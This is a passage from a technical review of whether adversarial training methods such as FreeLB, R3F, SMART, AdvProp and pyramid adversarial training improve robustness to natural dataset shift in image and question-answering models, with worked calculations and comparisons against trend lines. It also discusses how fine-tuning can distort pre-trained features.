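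Another test used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95% of the training examples show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network on these images. All ten models trained with a length limit lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when the background no longer matched the bird, as did six of the ten trained with a coordinate limit. The researchers also added noise to different parts of ordinary photographs. As the length limit grew, the models became less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise elsewhere.

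These results agree well with the theory, especially on the difference between the two kinds of limit. However, the composite and noisy images are synthetic shifts. The comparisons also don't fully control for accuracy. The adversarially trained models are less accurate overall, and an ordinary network with the same accuracy might rely on backgrounds just as much.

The evidence from ObjectNet, the study's one natural shift away from familiar backgrounds, has a similar weakness. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had a lower ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy than ordinary ones, and concluded that they were less robust even after allowing for accuracy. But this ratio also varies among ordinary models. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022) reports a vision transformer (ViT) with 72.8% accuracy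 on ImageNet and 17.4% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.24. A version with better regularisation scored 79.9% and 29.3%, a ratio of 0.37. Neither had adversarial training, so a less accurate model should have a lower ratio even without it. The correlation in Taori and colleagues' results is in the direction of harm but weak, at −0.26.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that a model can resist attack better by relying on a shortcut, a feature that would cause errors on data from another source. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually red and the other five usually green. The more consistently the tint matched the class in training, the higher the accuracy under attack on test images with the same tints.

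### Separate statistics for adversarial images

Some forms of adversarial training improve accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images with a method called AdvProp. They suspected that earlier attempts had lost accuracy because of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance over a batch of images. Adversarial images have different means and variances from clean ones, so one set of statistics for the mixture suits neither kind.

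AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images during training and shares all other layers. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images. On ResNet-50, training on both kinds of image without separate normalisation layers lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. Larger networks gained more. EfficientNet-B7, the largest in a family numbered B0 to B7, gained 0.7 points on ImageNet and 7.0 on ImageNet-A.

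Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises very quickly even among ordinary models, so a gain ten times as large under shift does not by itself show robustness. The last column gives the scores expected from a line through the ordinary B5 and B7 on logit axes.

| Model and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Expected on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B5, ordinary | 83.7% | 29.4% | – |
| B7, ordinary | 84.5% | 37.7% | – |
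| B5, AdvProp | 84.3% | 34.4% | 35.5% |
| B6, AdvProp | 84.8% | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| B7, AdvProp | 85.2% | 44.7% | 46.0% |
| B7, clean and adversarial images, no separate layers | 85.1% | 40.4% | 44.7% |

AdvProp's gains on ImageNet-A are therefore about what its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts, so there is no sign of effective robustness. The predictions are rough, because the line is based on two models and rounding alone could move them by a point or more. The version without separate normalisation layers improved on the ordinary B7 on both test sets but was about 4 points below the line, like Method D in the invented example. Separate normalisation seems to remove this deficit.

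Xie and colleagues also report gains on corrupted and artificially stylised images, but these are synthetic shifts. Taori and colleagues provide better evidence of robustness to natural shift. They found that an AdvProp model had 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, where its 57.8% accuracy was the highest of any model without extra training data.

AdvProp's main drawback is the computation it adds to training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that this increase is large, and that cutting training to 15 passes through the data to fit an ordinary compute budget severely reduced AdvProp's accuracy.

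### Structured perturbations

Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so Herrmann and colleagues needed another way to keep clean accuracy high. They reasoned that large pixel-by-pixel changes can destroy the object in an image, while a large but structured change, such as making a whole area brighter, leaves it recognisable. Their Pyramid Adversarial Training adds three perturbations to each image:

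1. The finest one changes every pixel separately by at most 6 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
2. The middle one changes each square of 16 × 16 pixels as a block, by up to ten times as much.
3. The coarsest one changes each square of 32 × 32 pixels as a block, by up to twenty times as much.

Herrmann and colleagues trained the model on both clean and perturbed images, as in AdvProp. They used the same dropout mask for the clean and perturbed versions of an image, much as FreeLB keeps one mask for all its passes.

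The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same network. Expected accuracy comes from a line on logit axes through the points for the two ordinary transformers mentioned above. The last column shows results for pyramid training without dropout on the perturbed images.

| Test set | Ordinary | Pyramid training | Expected at 81.7% on ImageNet | Pyramid training, dropout on clean images only |
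|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 79.9% | 81.7% | – | 79.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 67.5% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| ObjectNet | 29.3% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 29.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 17.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 38.2% | 47.7% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.1% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 40.3% |

Pyramid training raised accuracy on all five shifted sets, so its relative robustness was positive on each. The gains on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A were within 1.5 points of those predicted from its higher ImageNet accuracy. The gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings) exceeded the predictions by 5.8 and 3.5 points, respectively.

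The last column can be read without a fitted line, because this version's ImageNet accuracy was only half a point below the ordinary model's. It gained 14 points on renditions and 11 on sketches, but almost nothing on new photographs, and it lost over 3 points on ImageNet-A. So adversarial training can produce substantial effective robustness to one kind of natural shift without visibly helping with another.

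The likely reason is that paintings and drawings keep an object's shape but change its texture. Herrmann and colleagues' visualisations suggest that pyramid training makes the model less sensitive to texture and more sensitive to shape. This should matter less for a new collection of photographs, where both shape and texture are still informative. In language, adversarial training would bring a similar gain if the shift changed the features it discourages and kept the ones it favours. We can't assume that a move from encyclopedia articles to product reviews does this.

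When the perturbations at the same three scales were random instead of adversarial, accuracy was 39.8% on ImageNet-R and 30.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, little better than with ordinary training. The gain from adversarial training therefore depended on searching for harmful perturbations. If the same held for text, adversarial methods like FreeLB and SMART would have an advantage over R3F.

Pyramid training takes several extra passes for each update. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reduces this computation by using one set of perturbations for all images and updating it with gradients that training already computes, an idea close to FreeAT. In one comparison, training took 26.6 hours instead of 36.5, and ImageNet accuracy was 74.9% instead of 73.5%. This makes the method more practical, but ImageNet accuracy is an ID result.

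### Transfer to new tasks

A model can also have good features for new data even if its own predictions on that data are poor. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to 12 other classification tasks, such as recognising aircraft, food or flowers. They either trained a new linear classifier on the network's fixed features or fine-tuned the whole network. The table shows some of the accuracies, averaged over ten runs.

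| Task | Fixed features: ordinary → adversarial | Whole network: ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 → 95.5 | 97.7 → 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 → 81.2 | 86.2 → 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 → 44.2 | 86.2 → 86.3 |
| Flowers | 91.8 → 92.1 | 97.1 → 96.9 |
| Average of all 12 | +5.2 | +0.8 |

With fixed features, the adversarially trained networks had the higher average on every task. With full fine-tuning, they were ahead on nine, tied on one and slightly behind on two. They had this advantage despite being less accurate on ImageNet, where higher accuracy normally goes with better transfer. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness separately help transfer. Among six networks trained with the same perturbation limit, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

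This is strong evidence that adversarial training can produce useful features. But like the probes used to study representational collapse, it doesn't test robustness to dataset shift, because every network received labelled examples of the new task. An adversarially trained network could have excellent features for product photographs and still misclassify them if its classifier relies on backgrounds that were informative only in ImageNet.

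Salman and colleagues also chose the best perturbation limit for each task, using separate runs to avoid favouring a limit that did well by chance. The best limit was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but usually about a tenth as large for the other tasks. They suspect the best limit depends on how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR images have only 32 × 32 pixels, and when they reduced the images of all 12 tasks to that size, the limit's effect became much more similar across tasks. As with FreeLB's settings, choosing the limit this way requires labelled data from the new source.

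These experiments also differ from FreeLB in the order of training. They begin with adversarial training and follow it with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas FreeLB starts with an ordinary pre-trained model and adds perturbations during fine-tuning.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP follows the same order as FreeLB. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions from the web. It can classify images without further training by comparing each one with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch". CLIP is robust to natural shift but vulnerable to almost any adversarial attack. In *R-TPT* (2025), a small attack reduced one version's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%. Robustness to natural shift therefore doesn't require robustness to adversarial perturbations.

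*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares several versions of CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of small images in 200 classes. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 59.7% on unaltered ImageNet images. Every fine-tuned version scored lower, and one fell to 27.8%. Accuracy also fell on images unlike those used for fine-tuning, from 65.4% to as low as 27.8% on flowers and from 20.1% to as low as 3.2% on aircraft. The fine-tuned models gained little resistance to the strong attack in this comparison. The version that scored 27.8% on unaltered ImageNet images scored 3.1% under attack.

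These large negative values of relative robustness suggest that adversarial fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can seriously damage a broadly trained model, but they don't show how much of the damage the perturbations cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet might also reduce CLIP's accuracy on flowers and aircraft, because it trains the model on a small set of unrelated classes. Separating the two effects requires a paired comparison like the one for FreeLB, with an ordinary fine-tuned copy of CLIP as the control. Testing both copies on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A would show whether the perturbations help or harm under the natural shifts used to test other image models.

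Methods that defend CLIP at test time avoid this fine-tuning. R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each test image and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It raised ImageNet accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 47.7%. On unaltered images, including those from natural ImageNet variants, its accuracy was close to that of an earlier prompt-tuning method with no defence against attack.

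## Whether small perturbations resemble natural shift

R3F and FreeLB may have failed to help on question answering because they train a model to tolerate tiny changes in its input embeddings, while product reviews differ from encyclopedia articles in larger ways. The image experiments of Yi and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly raised accuracy on images with random noise, which resembles the training perturbations, and lowered it on images with fog, which doesn't. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on images with fog as well. Whether the explanation holds for text depends on what changes between one source and another.

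### Four test sets that differ mainly in their text

The test sets of Miller and colleagues, which later papers call SquadShifts, come close to isolating the effect of the text. For the Wikipedia set, the researchers drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators used. They took versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that changes in language over time would matter little. The newspaper articles date from 2015, and because their paragraphs are short, the researchers merged some with the paragraph that followed. The Reddit posts date from January 2016, with each link replaced by a marker word. In every set, one crowdworker wrote and answered up to five questions per paragraph, and at least two others answered the same questions.

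The table shows the average loss compared with the original SQuAD questions.

| Source | Articles, posts or reviews | Models, F1 | Models, exact match | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 48 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 797 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 |

People lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions, even though the source was unchanged. Only about 0.3 of the 3.0 points they lost on Amazon is therefore specific to product reviews. With about 1,000 questions per set, a difference that small could be chance. The same subtraction for the models leaves a loss of about 16 points.

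The human scores show that the reviews contain clear answers. But the people in the study were graduate students and postdocs who had presumably read many product reviews before, so their scores don't show how a reader who had learned the task only from Wikipedia would do.

### What the mix of questions can explain

To look for causes, Miller and colleagues sorted the questions into categories and asked how much a change in the mix would lower a model's score. The prediction is

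predicted F1 = Σ (share of category c in the new set) × (the model's F1 on category c in SQuAD)

Suppose a model scores 100 on questions with one type of answer and 75 on questions with another. If SQuAD has equal numbers of both, the model averages 87.5. If the new set has 30% of the first type and 70% of the second, its predicted average is 82.5, so the change in mix explains a loss of 5 points.

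The predictions were far too optimistic. A change in the types of answer accounts for two or three of the 14 points lost on Reddit. Syntactic divergence, a measure of how differently the question and the answer sentence are constructed, accounts for 1.9 points. Differences in the number of words or sentences per paragraph don't explain the losses either.

Miller and colleagues also hand-labelled 192 questions from each set by the kind of reasoning they require. Questions that are worded differently from the passage, and that take world knowledge to connect to it, made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, but it can't account for the losses. Even a model that scored zero on all such questions and 100 on all others would lose only 12.0 points on Reddit and 10.5 on Amazon from the change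 in their share.

Questions that require combining several sentences also became more common, rising from 8.9% in SQuAD to 16.7% in the Amazon set. But their share was also 16.7% in the newspaper set, where models lost only 3.8 points.

This method has an important limit because it assumes each category is equally hard in both sources. Within a category, a question that needs knowledge about saucepans may be harder for a SQuAD model than one that needs knowledge about history. Miller and colleagues have good evidence that a change in the mix of questions is not the main cause, but the same kinds of question could still have become harder.

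### Topic, style and accepted answers

Much of the loss probably comes from the text itself, either its topic, its style or both. The newspaper set suggests that style matters more. Newspapers cover many subjects that SQuAD's articles don't, but their prose is edited, and models did nearly as well on them as on Wikipedia. Models did much worse on Reddit posts and product reviews, which are informal, unedited and often in the first person. This evidence is only suggestive, because topic and style change together in all three sources. Rewriting the Wikipedia passages in the style of product reviews, with the facts unchanged, would help to separate the two effects.

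Stability under embedding perturbation would not obviously help with either. A word that the model rarely saw in fine-tuning has its own embedding, not a slightly displaced version of a familiar word's. Even a typing error can be a large change, because the model may split the misspelt word into quite different pieces.

Training a model to give stable predictions under small perturbations also doesn't teach it to make inferences it currently misses. If a model can't connect "the handle got hot" with a question about a pan's design flaw, the penalties in SMART and R3F encourage it to give the same wrong answer when the input is perturbed.

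Datasets can also differ in what annotators accept as an answer. Suppose SQuAD's annotators would mark "gravity" and another dataset's annotators would mark "the force of gravity". A model that returns "gravity" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 on the second dataset, so its F1 is 0.5, although it has understood the passage. Greater stability cannot help here, because the reference answer has changed. Yi and colleagues' theorem also excludes this case by assuming that the same input has the same label probabilities in every source.

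SquadShifts keeps such differences small by using the same instructions for each source, but probably doesn't remove them. Exact match fell 7.4 points more than F1 on Amazon, and 3.1 points more on the new Wikipedia set, so more of the models' answers on Amazon overlapped with a reference answer without matching it. Amazon also has more answers that are adjective phrases, and whether to mark "sturdy" or "very sturdy" is often a matter of taste. Miller and colleagues found that the models' scores fell proportionally less on questions where the annotators agreed, though such questions may also be easier.

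XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 but about 40 points of exact match on the newspaper articles, far more than similar models. Replacing special punctuation marks with plain ones didn't fix this, and the cause remains unclear.

Stability may be most likely to help with errors at the edges of an answer. If two possible end words have nearly equal scores, a small change in the input can switch the choice between them, and a smoother model might switch less often. But this would help only if the boundary the model scored highest was the one the new annotators wanted.

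### How far the perturbations reach

The perturbations in R3F and FreeLB differ greatly in size. Take an input of 384 word pieces with 1,024 numbers each, a plausible size for a large model on SQuAD. It has 393,216 coordinates. R3F adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each one, so the whole perturbation has a length of about

0.00001 × √393,216 = 0.0063

Awadalla and colleagues tested FreeLB with a limit of 0.6, nearly a hundred times as large. Zhu and colleagues' published algorithm applies the limit to the perturbation of the whole input, so longer texts leave less for each word. *TAVAT* (2020), which proposes separate limits for individual words, also describes earlier methods of this kind as normalising the perturbation over the entire sequence.

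The next table is for a perturbation spread evenly over the input. The last row uses a perturbation length of about 0.36, which FreeLB reached with Awadalla and colleagues' settings, according to the calculation in the section on their study.

| Perturbation | Whole input | Each word piece | Each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3F | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| FreeLB, at its limit | 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |
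| FreeLB, as tested | 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |

The distance between embeddings determines whether these perturbations could turn one word into another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 word pieces in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106.

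R3F's noise would have to reach 3,000 times its standard deviation in at least one coordinate to turn one member of even the closest pair into the other, which will never happen. SMART can't do it either, because it limits the perturbation to 0.00001 in each coordinate.

FreeLB can concentrate its perturbation on a few words. In Awadalla and colleagues' test, the perturbation was a random start plus at most one uphill step of length 0.1. The random start adds very little to any one coordinate, so even if the whole step went into a single coordinate, the total change there would be just over 0.10, which is less than the median distance of 0.106. More than half of BERT-tiny's vocabulary would therefore be out of reach. In practice the step is spread over many coordinates, which puts nearly all the rest out of reach too.

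These distances come from a much smaller model than those in the question answering study, and embeddings may be closer together or further apart in larger models. With more steps and the full limit of 0.6, FreeLB might also turn one word into a near neighbour. But a change from an encyclopedia article to a product review replaces most of the words in a passage.

### Whether the theory covers any change of source

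Yi and colleagues' theorem covers only distributions close to the training data, and the spacing between word embeddings shows how restrictive this is for text.

In the version of the theorem with p = ∞, the distance between two distributions is the furthest that any input has to move to turn one into the other. Real texts consist of whole words, so if two distributions of real texts differ at all, at least one word has to become another word. With BERT-tiny's embeddings, this moves some coordinate by at least 0.030. A ball of radius 0.001 around a distribution of real texts therefore contains no other distribution of real texts, not even one with the same texts in different proportions.

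The version with p = 2 uses a kind of average distance, so it can cover a change in a very small share of the texts. But suppose that half of the 384 positions in a passage hold different words in the two sources, each at the median distance from its nearest neighbour. The distance between the passages is then at least

0.106 × √192 ≈ 1.5

This is about four times the length of FreeLB's perturbation in the question answering test. The theorem covers a much smaller radius still, because covering sources within r requires stability over a radius of 2r/ε. If a model were stable up to 0.36 with ε = 0.1, the theorem would cover only sources within 0.018.

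By this estimate, Wikipedia and Amazon reviews are far outside the theorem's range. Distances between the models' internal representations might be smaller, since a model can represent "good kettle" and "great kettle" similarly. But the theorem would then apply only if the model were stable under perturbations of those representations, which training on perturbed embeddings doesn't directly ensure.

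### Why size alone doesn't explain the null result

The small size of FreeLB's perturbations doesn't rule out a benefit under natural shift. Even a new ID passage from Wikipedia differs from every training passage in most of its words, so it also lies far outside the region that the perturbations cover. Yet FreeLB often improves ID performance. On MNLI, for example, it raised BERT-base's accuracy by about a point on new examples from familiar genres. The method must therefore affect how the model handles inputs well beyond the immediate surroundings of each training example. It probably makes the model smoother or simpler overall, which could help under natural shift too.

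The theorem gives a sufficient condition for good performance, so a method can still help where the condition fails. Yi and colleagues' gains on full-length film reviews and on letters are examples, if they hold up in repeated runs.

Yi and colleagues also give some indirect evidence that stability and OOD performance are correlated. They perturbed the embeddings of texts from MRPC and CoLA by up to 0.001 per coordinate and measured how much the last layer's output changed. It changed less in BERT than in a randomly initialised network of the same architecture, and less still in RoBERTa, which earlier research had found to generalise better than BERT to OOD data. But RoBERTa was also pre-trained on more data and for more updates than BERT. Either difference could explain both its stability and its better generalisation, so the comparison doesn't show that one causes the other.

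### Features that work only in the training data

A more convincing explanation is that small perturbations do not remove a model's shortcuts. If a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, a model can rely on it and still be accurate and stable around every training example.

In this example, a classifier has two inputs, each +1 or −1. The core feature x₁ determines the label. The spurious feature x₂ always agrees with x₁ in the training data but is unrelated to x₁ in data from a new source. The table compares three linear models under the logistic loss used earlier. Worst-case loss is calculated with a perturbation of length 0.1.

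| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Accuracy in the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.049 | 0.065 | 100% |
| (0, 3) | 0.049 | 0.065 | 50% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.049 | 0.060 | 75% |

Neither ordinary nor adversarial training favours either of the first two models over the other, although one is perfect in the new source and the other is no better than guessing. Adversarial training favours the third model, which spreads its weight over both features. In the new source, that model is right whenever the features agree and no better than guessing when they don't. R3F also favours the third model, because random noise changes its score less than it changes the others'. Moayeri and colleagues describe this mechanism for image models.

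A larger perturbation wouldn't solve the problem. Reversing x₂ in this example takes a perturbation of length at least 2, and a perturbation of that length can reverse x₁ just as easily. The method would need information about which of the two changes leaves the label intact, and the perturbation's length doesn't provide it.

A passage in the newspaper test set shows how this could happen in question answering. The writer recalls that his family could almost field a baseball team, while another family could supply an entire football lineup. One question asks which sport the writer's family could fill a team in. A model that picks the first sport in the passage would correctly answer "baseball", and would give the same answer under any tiny perturbation. It would fail on a similar passage that mentioned the other family first. FreeLB would discourage this shortcut only if it made the model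 unstable.

Shortcuts that depend on very small differences between inputs make a model unstable because they require large weights, which training against perturbations discourages. FreeLB and R3F could therefore help if a model's errors on product reviews came mainly from these shortcuts. But a feature such as the order of two nouns in a passage, or the presence of a particular word, can be robust to noise and still mislead the model on text from a new source.

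### Structured and semantic perturbations

Proponents could reply that the problem is the choice of perturbation, and that a method should use the kinds of change that occur in natural shift. It might alter the style of a passage, replace words with synonyms or reorder sentences, and require the model to give the same answer. In the example with two features, suppose we add a copy of each training example with x₂ reversed and the label unchanged. The average loss stays at 0.049 for the model that uses only x₁, but rises to 0.37 for the model that uses both features and to 1.55 for the one that uses only x₂, so training would now select the right model.

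Pyramid perturbations, which make large, structured changes to images, give this reply some support. They led to clear gains on drawings and paintings but little or no effective robustness on new photographs, so the benefit depended on whether the perturbations matched the shift.

In language, some methods change the shape of the embedding perturbation. *TAVAT* lets words with larger gradients move further. If ηᵢ is the perturbation of word i, the method scales it by

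nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / max over j of ‖ηⱼ‖

and then applies a limit to the whole sequence. If three words have perturbations of length 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, their scaling factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. This concentrates the perturbation on the words that matter most to the model's loss. It is a sensible refinement, but those words may include the shortcut as well as the real evidence, and the perturbed embeddings still don't correspond to actual text.

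Other researchers have made the perturbations larger. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) tested FreeLB against attacks that replace words in a text. Raising FreeLB's limit on perturbation size from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 36.1% to 45.8%, and under BERT-Attack from 40.0% to 42.5%. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 95.5% to 94.9%. The size of the embedding perturbations can therefore affect how a model responds to changes of whole words. The paper then removes the limit, so that only the number and size of the steps restrict the perturbation.

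It is still unclear how large the perturbations should be. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) notes that FreeLB and similar methods usually take only about three steps, which keeps their perturbations small, and questions whether this is the best choice. It compares step sizes by accuracy on clean text and accuracy under attack. Neither measures performance on text from a new source, so larger perturbations could do well on both and still not help on product reviews.

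A perturbation large enough to turn a word into its synonym might also turn it into its opposite, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. Training the model to ignore a change from "good" to "bad" would teach it to ignore the meaning of the text.

Editing the text directly avoids embeddings that match no word, but it doesn't always help. For example, EDA, which makes small random edits, brought no significant improvement in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. However, random edits are a crude form of semantic perturbation and may accidentally change the label.

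More careful edits could work better than small perturbations. Miller and colleagues mention work by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) and by Gardner and colleagues (2020) that tested models on small but meaningful changes to individual examples. An editor might change "a gripping film" to "a tedious film" and leave the rest of a review alone. A model that relies on the name of an actor will give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong. Training on such pairs teaches the model which change matters, whereas FreeLB only teaches it to ignore changes. Editing examples this way takes more work, since someone has to decide the correct label after each edit.

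Even meaningful changes to a text may not affect models the way a change of source does. Miller and colleagues tested models on Jia and Liang's attack, which selects the worst distracting sentence for each model, and on a version that adds one of the candidate sentences at random. The random version doesn't depend on the model, so it should be closer to natural shift. But SQuAD scores explained only 79% of the variation in performance on it, compared with 89% or more on each of the natural test sets. Some models must therefore handle distracting sentences much better or worse than expected from their SQuAD scores, and this difference doesn't necessarily carry over to product reviews.

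Training on varied real data is the natural benchmark for these methods. Miller and colleagues tested models from the MRQA shared task, which were trained on SQuAD and five other question answering datasets. The best of these, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, and was well above the trend line. Many of the others showed little or no gain in robustness. If adding five datasets of real questions doesn't reliably improve robustness, artificially rewording a single dataset may not either.

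Today's language models make a stronger form of semantic perturbation practical. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues perturbed embeddings partly because replacing words without changing the label seemed to require human checks. A current model could rewrite SQuAD's passages as forum posts or reviews while keeping each answer, and a second model could check that it was still correct. Researchers could then fine-tune one copy of a model on the rewritten passages, one with FreeLB and one in the ordinary way, and compare them on the real Reddit and Amazon questions. The ordinary copy should train on each original passage one extra time, to keep the amount of training equal. If only the rewritten passages moved a model above the trend, that would be good evidence that FreeLB's perturbations are the wrong kind. If neither method did, the type of perturbation would be a less likely explanation, unless the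 rewritten passages were poor imitations of what people post.

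## What fine-tuning does to pre-trained knowledge

R3F and FreeLB may also have failed on question answering because a model's robustness comes mostly from pre-training, and neither method stops fine-tuning from reducing it. If so, a different kind of perturbation would not help much. A method would need to preserve the pre-trained knowledge that helps a model handle text from new sources.

### GPT models before and after fine-tuning

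Large generative models can often answer questions without fine-tuning. A zero-shot prompt contains only the passage and the question, while in-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Awadalla and colleagues tested models both ways, using one or four SQuAD examples for in-context learning. At the same SQuAD score, these models performed well above the trend for fine-tuned models on the other 15 datasets.

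The researchers then fine-tuned GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. Average effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose, even though 1,024 examples are only about 1% of SQuAD's training set.

When trained on few examples, models that wrote out the answer were more robust than models with a new output layer for marking the answer in the passage. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that writing out the answer uses the model's existing weights and so keeps some of its zero-shot robustness.

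A model's effective robustness can fall without the model forgetting anything. Suppose a model improves from 40 to 70 F1 on SQuAD and from 40 to 55 on other datasets, where the trend predicts 30 and then 52. Its effective robustness falls from 10 points to 3, but it has improved on both. In the study, the best model on SQuAD did about as well on the other datasets as the best in-context model, and over 10 points better on SQuAD. The fine-tuned models may mainly have learned things that help only on SQuAD, such as how long an answer its annotators preferred.

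The training-data mismatch that Shi and colleagues identified could also explain part of the measured fall, since SQuAD becomes in-distribution for a GPT model only through fine-tuning.

SearchQA was an exception to the pattern, as only two large zero-shot or in-context models, GPT-J and OPT-175B, had extra robustness there. One possible reason is that the in-context tests cut each test passage to 200 tokens. SearchQA's passages are collections of search results, so the cut may have removed some of the answers.

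### Freezing most of the weights

Awadalla and colleagues' models stayed on the trend when fine-tuned with adapters, LoRA or prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the frozen network processes along with the text. These methods freeze most of the pre-trained weights, so they should have preserved robustness if fine-tuning erodes it by changing those weights.

This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the damage depends on how many weights change, but it doesn't rule out damage to the model's representations. An adapter changes what the later layers receive, so a few new parameters can alter the representation of every word. The study also trained these models for up to 15 passes through the data, compared with two for full fine-tuning, and kept the version with the best SQuAD score, so the models could easily have specialised in SQuAD.

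Linear probing would be a stricter test. It freezes the whole pre-trained network and trains only a linear output layer, so the representations can't change. The question answering study didn't include it, but there is good evidence on it from image classification.

### How an untrained output layer distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for the erosion. Fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained output layer. While that layer learns the task, the layers below it also change to suit the training data. The representations of other inputs change less, so the finished output layer fits them poorly.

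A two-input network shows how this works. Let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂, and let the network compute

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pre-training has found the ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero, so the model can learn only that the input (1, 0) has the answer 1.

Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and finds v = 1, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together. With very small steps on the squared error, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1. Training ends when v · b₁ = 1, which gives v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The network computes x₁ + 0.786x₂. It fits the training data exactly but outputs 0.786 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

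Stopping early wouldn't help, because the weight on x₂ equals v throughout training, and v rises from 0 but gets no closer to 1 than its final value of 0.786. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result for two-layer linear networks. If the pre-trained features are perfect and the new data include directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning from a random or zero output layer has some OOD error at every point in training, while linear probing has none. The result requires mild conditions on the angles between the features and the data, and real networks aren't linear.

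Their experiments on real networks mostly agree with the theory. Across ten shifts in image classification, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% OOD accuracy and linear probing 66.2%, although fine-tuning was about two points better on ID data. When the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy, fine-tuning still reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

The measured distortion gives weaker support. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

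### Whether SMART and R3F limit drift

Jiang and colleagues write that SMART's proximal term can "effectively retain the knowledge" in the pre-trained model. But the term compares the model with a moving average of its recent parameters, so small changes can add up. If 1,000 updates each changed the output by the same small amount in the same direction, the KL divergence between the first and last models would be about a million times that of one update.

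How quickly the pre-trained parameters fade from this average depends on the size of the dataset. Take a batch size of 32 and six passes through the data, both within the settings that Jiang and colleagues used. RTE then needs about 470 updates, and the pre-trained parameters still make up 41% of the average at the end:

0.99⁴⁷ × 0.999⁴²³ ≈ 0.41

Training on SST-2 takes about 12,600 updates, and the share falls to about three in a million within the first tenth. On a dataset the size of SQuAD, the term would also lose nearly all connection with the pre-trained model.

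Even on RTE, the term may protect little pre-trained knowledge. It compares outputs, and the starting model's untrained output layer makes nearly arbitrary predictions on the new task. Matching those predictions wouldn't preserve the knowledge in the layers below. Removing the term also lowered scores by at most 0.2 points on any of the five GLUE tasks tested.

R3F has an even weaker connection to the pre-trained model. Aghajanyan and colleagues say they want guarantees that representations "do not forget the original pre-trained representations", and begin with a rule that limits how far each update can move them. Their final loss replaces this limit with a penalty on outputs that change under noise, so a model can forget most of its pre-training and still have a low penalty. A network that gave every input the same output would have a penalty of zero. Only the task loss prevents this, and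 it preserves only what the task requires.

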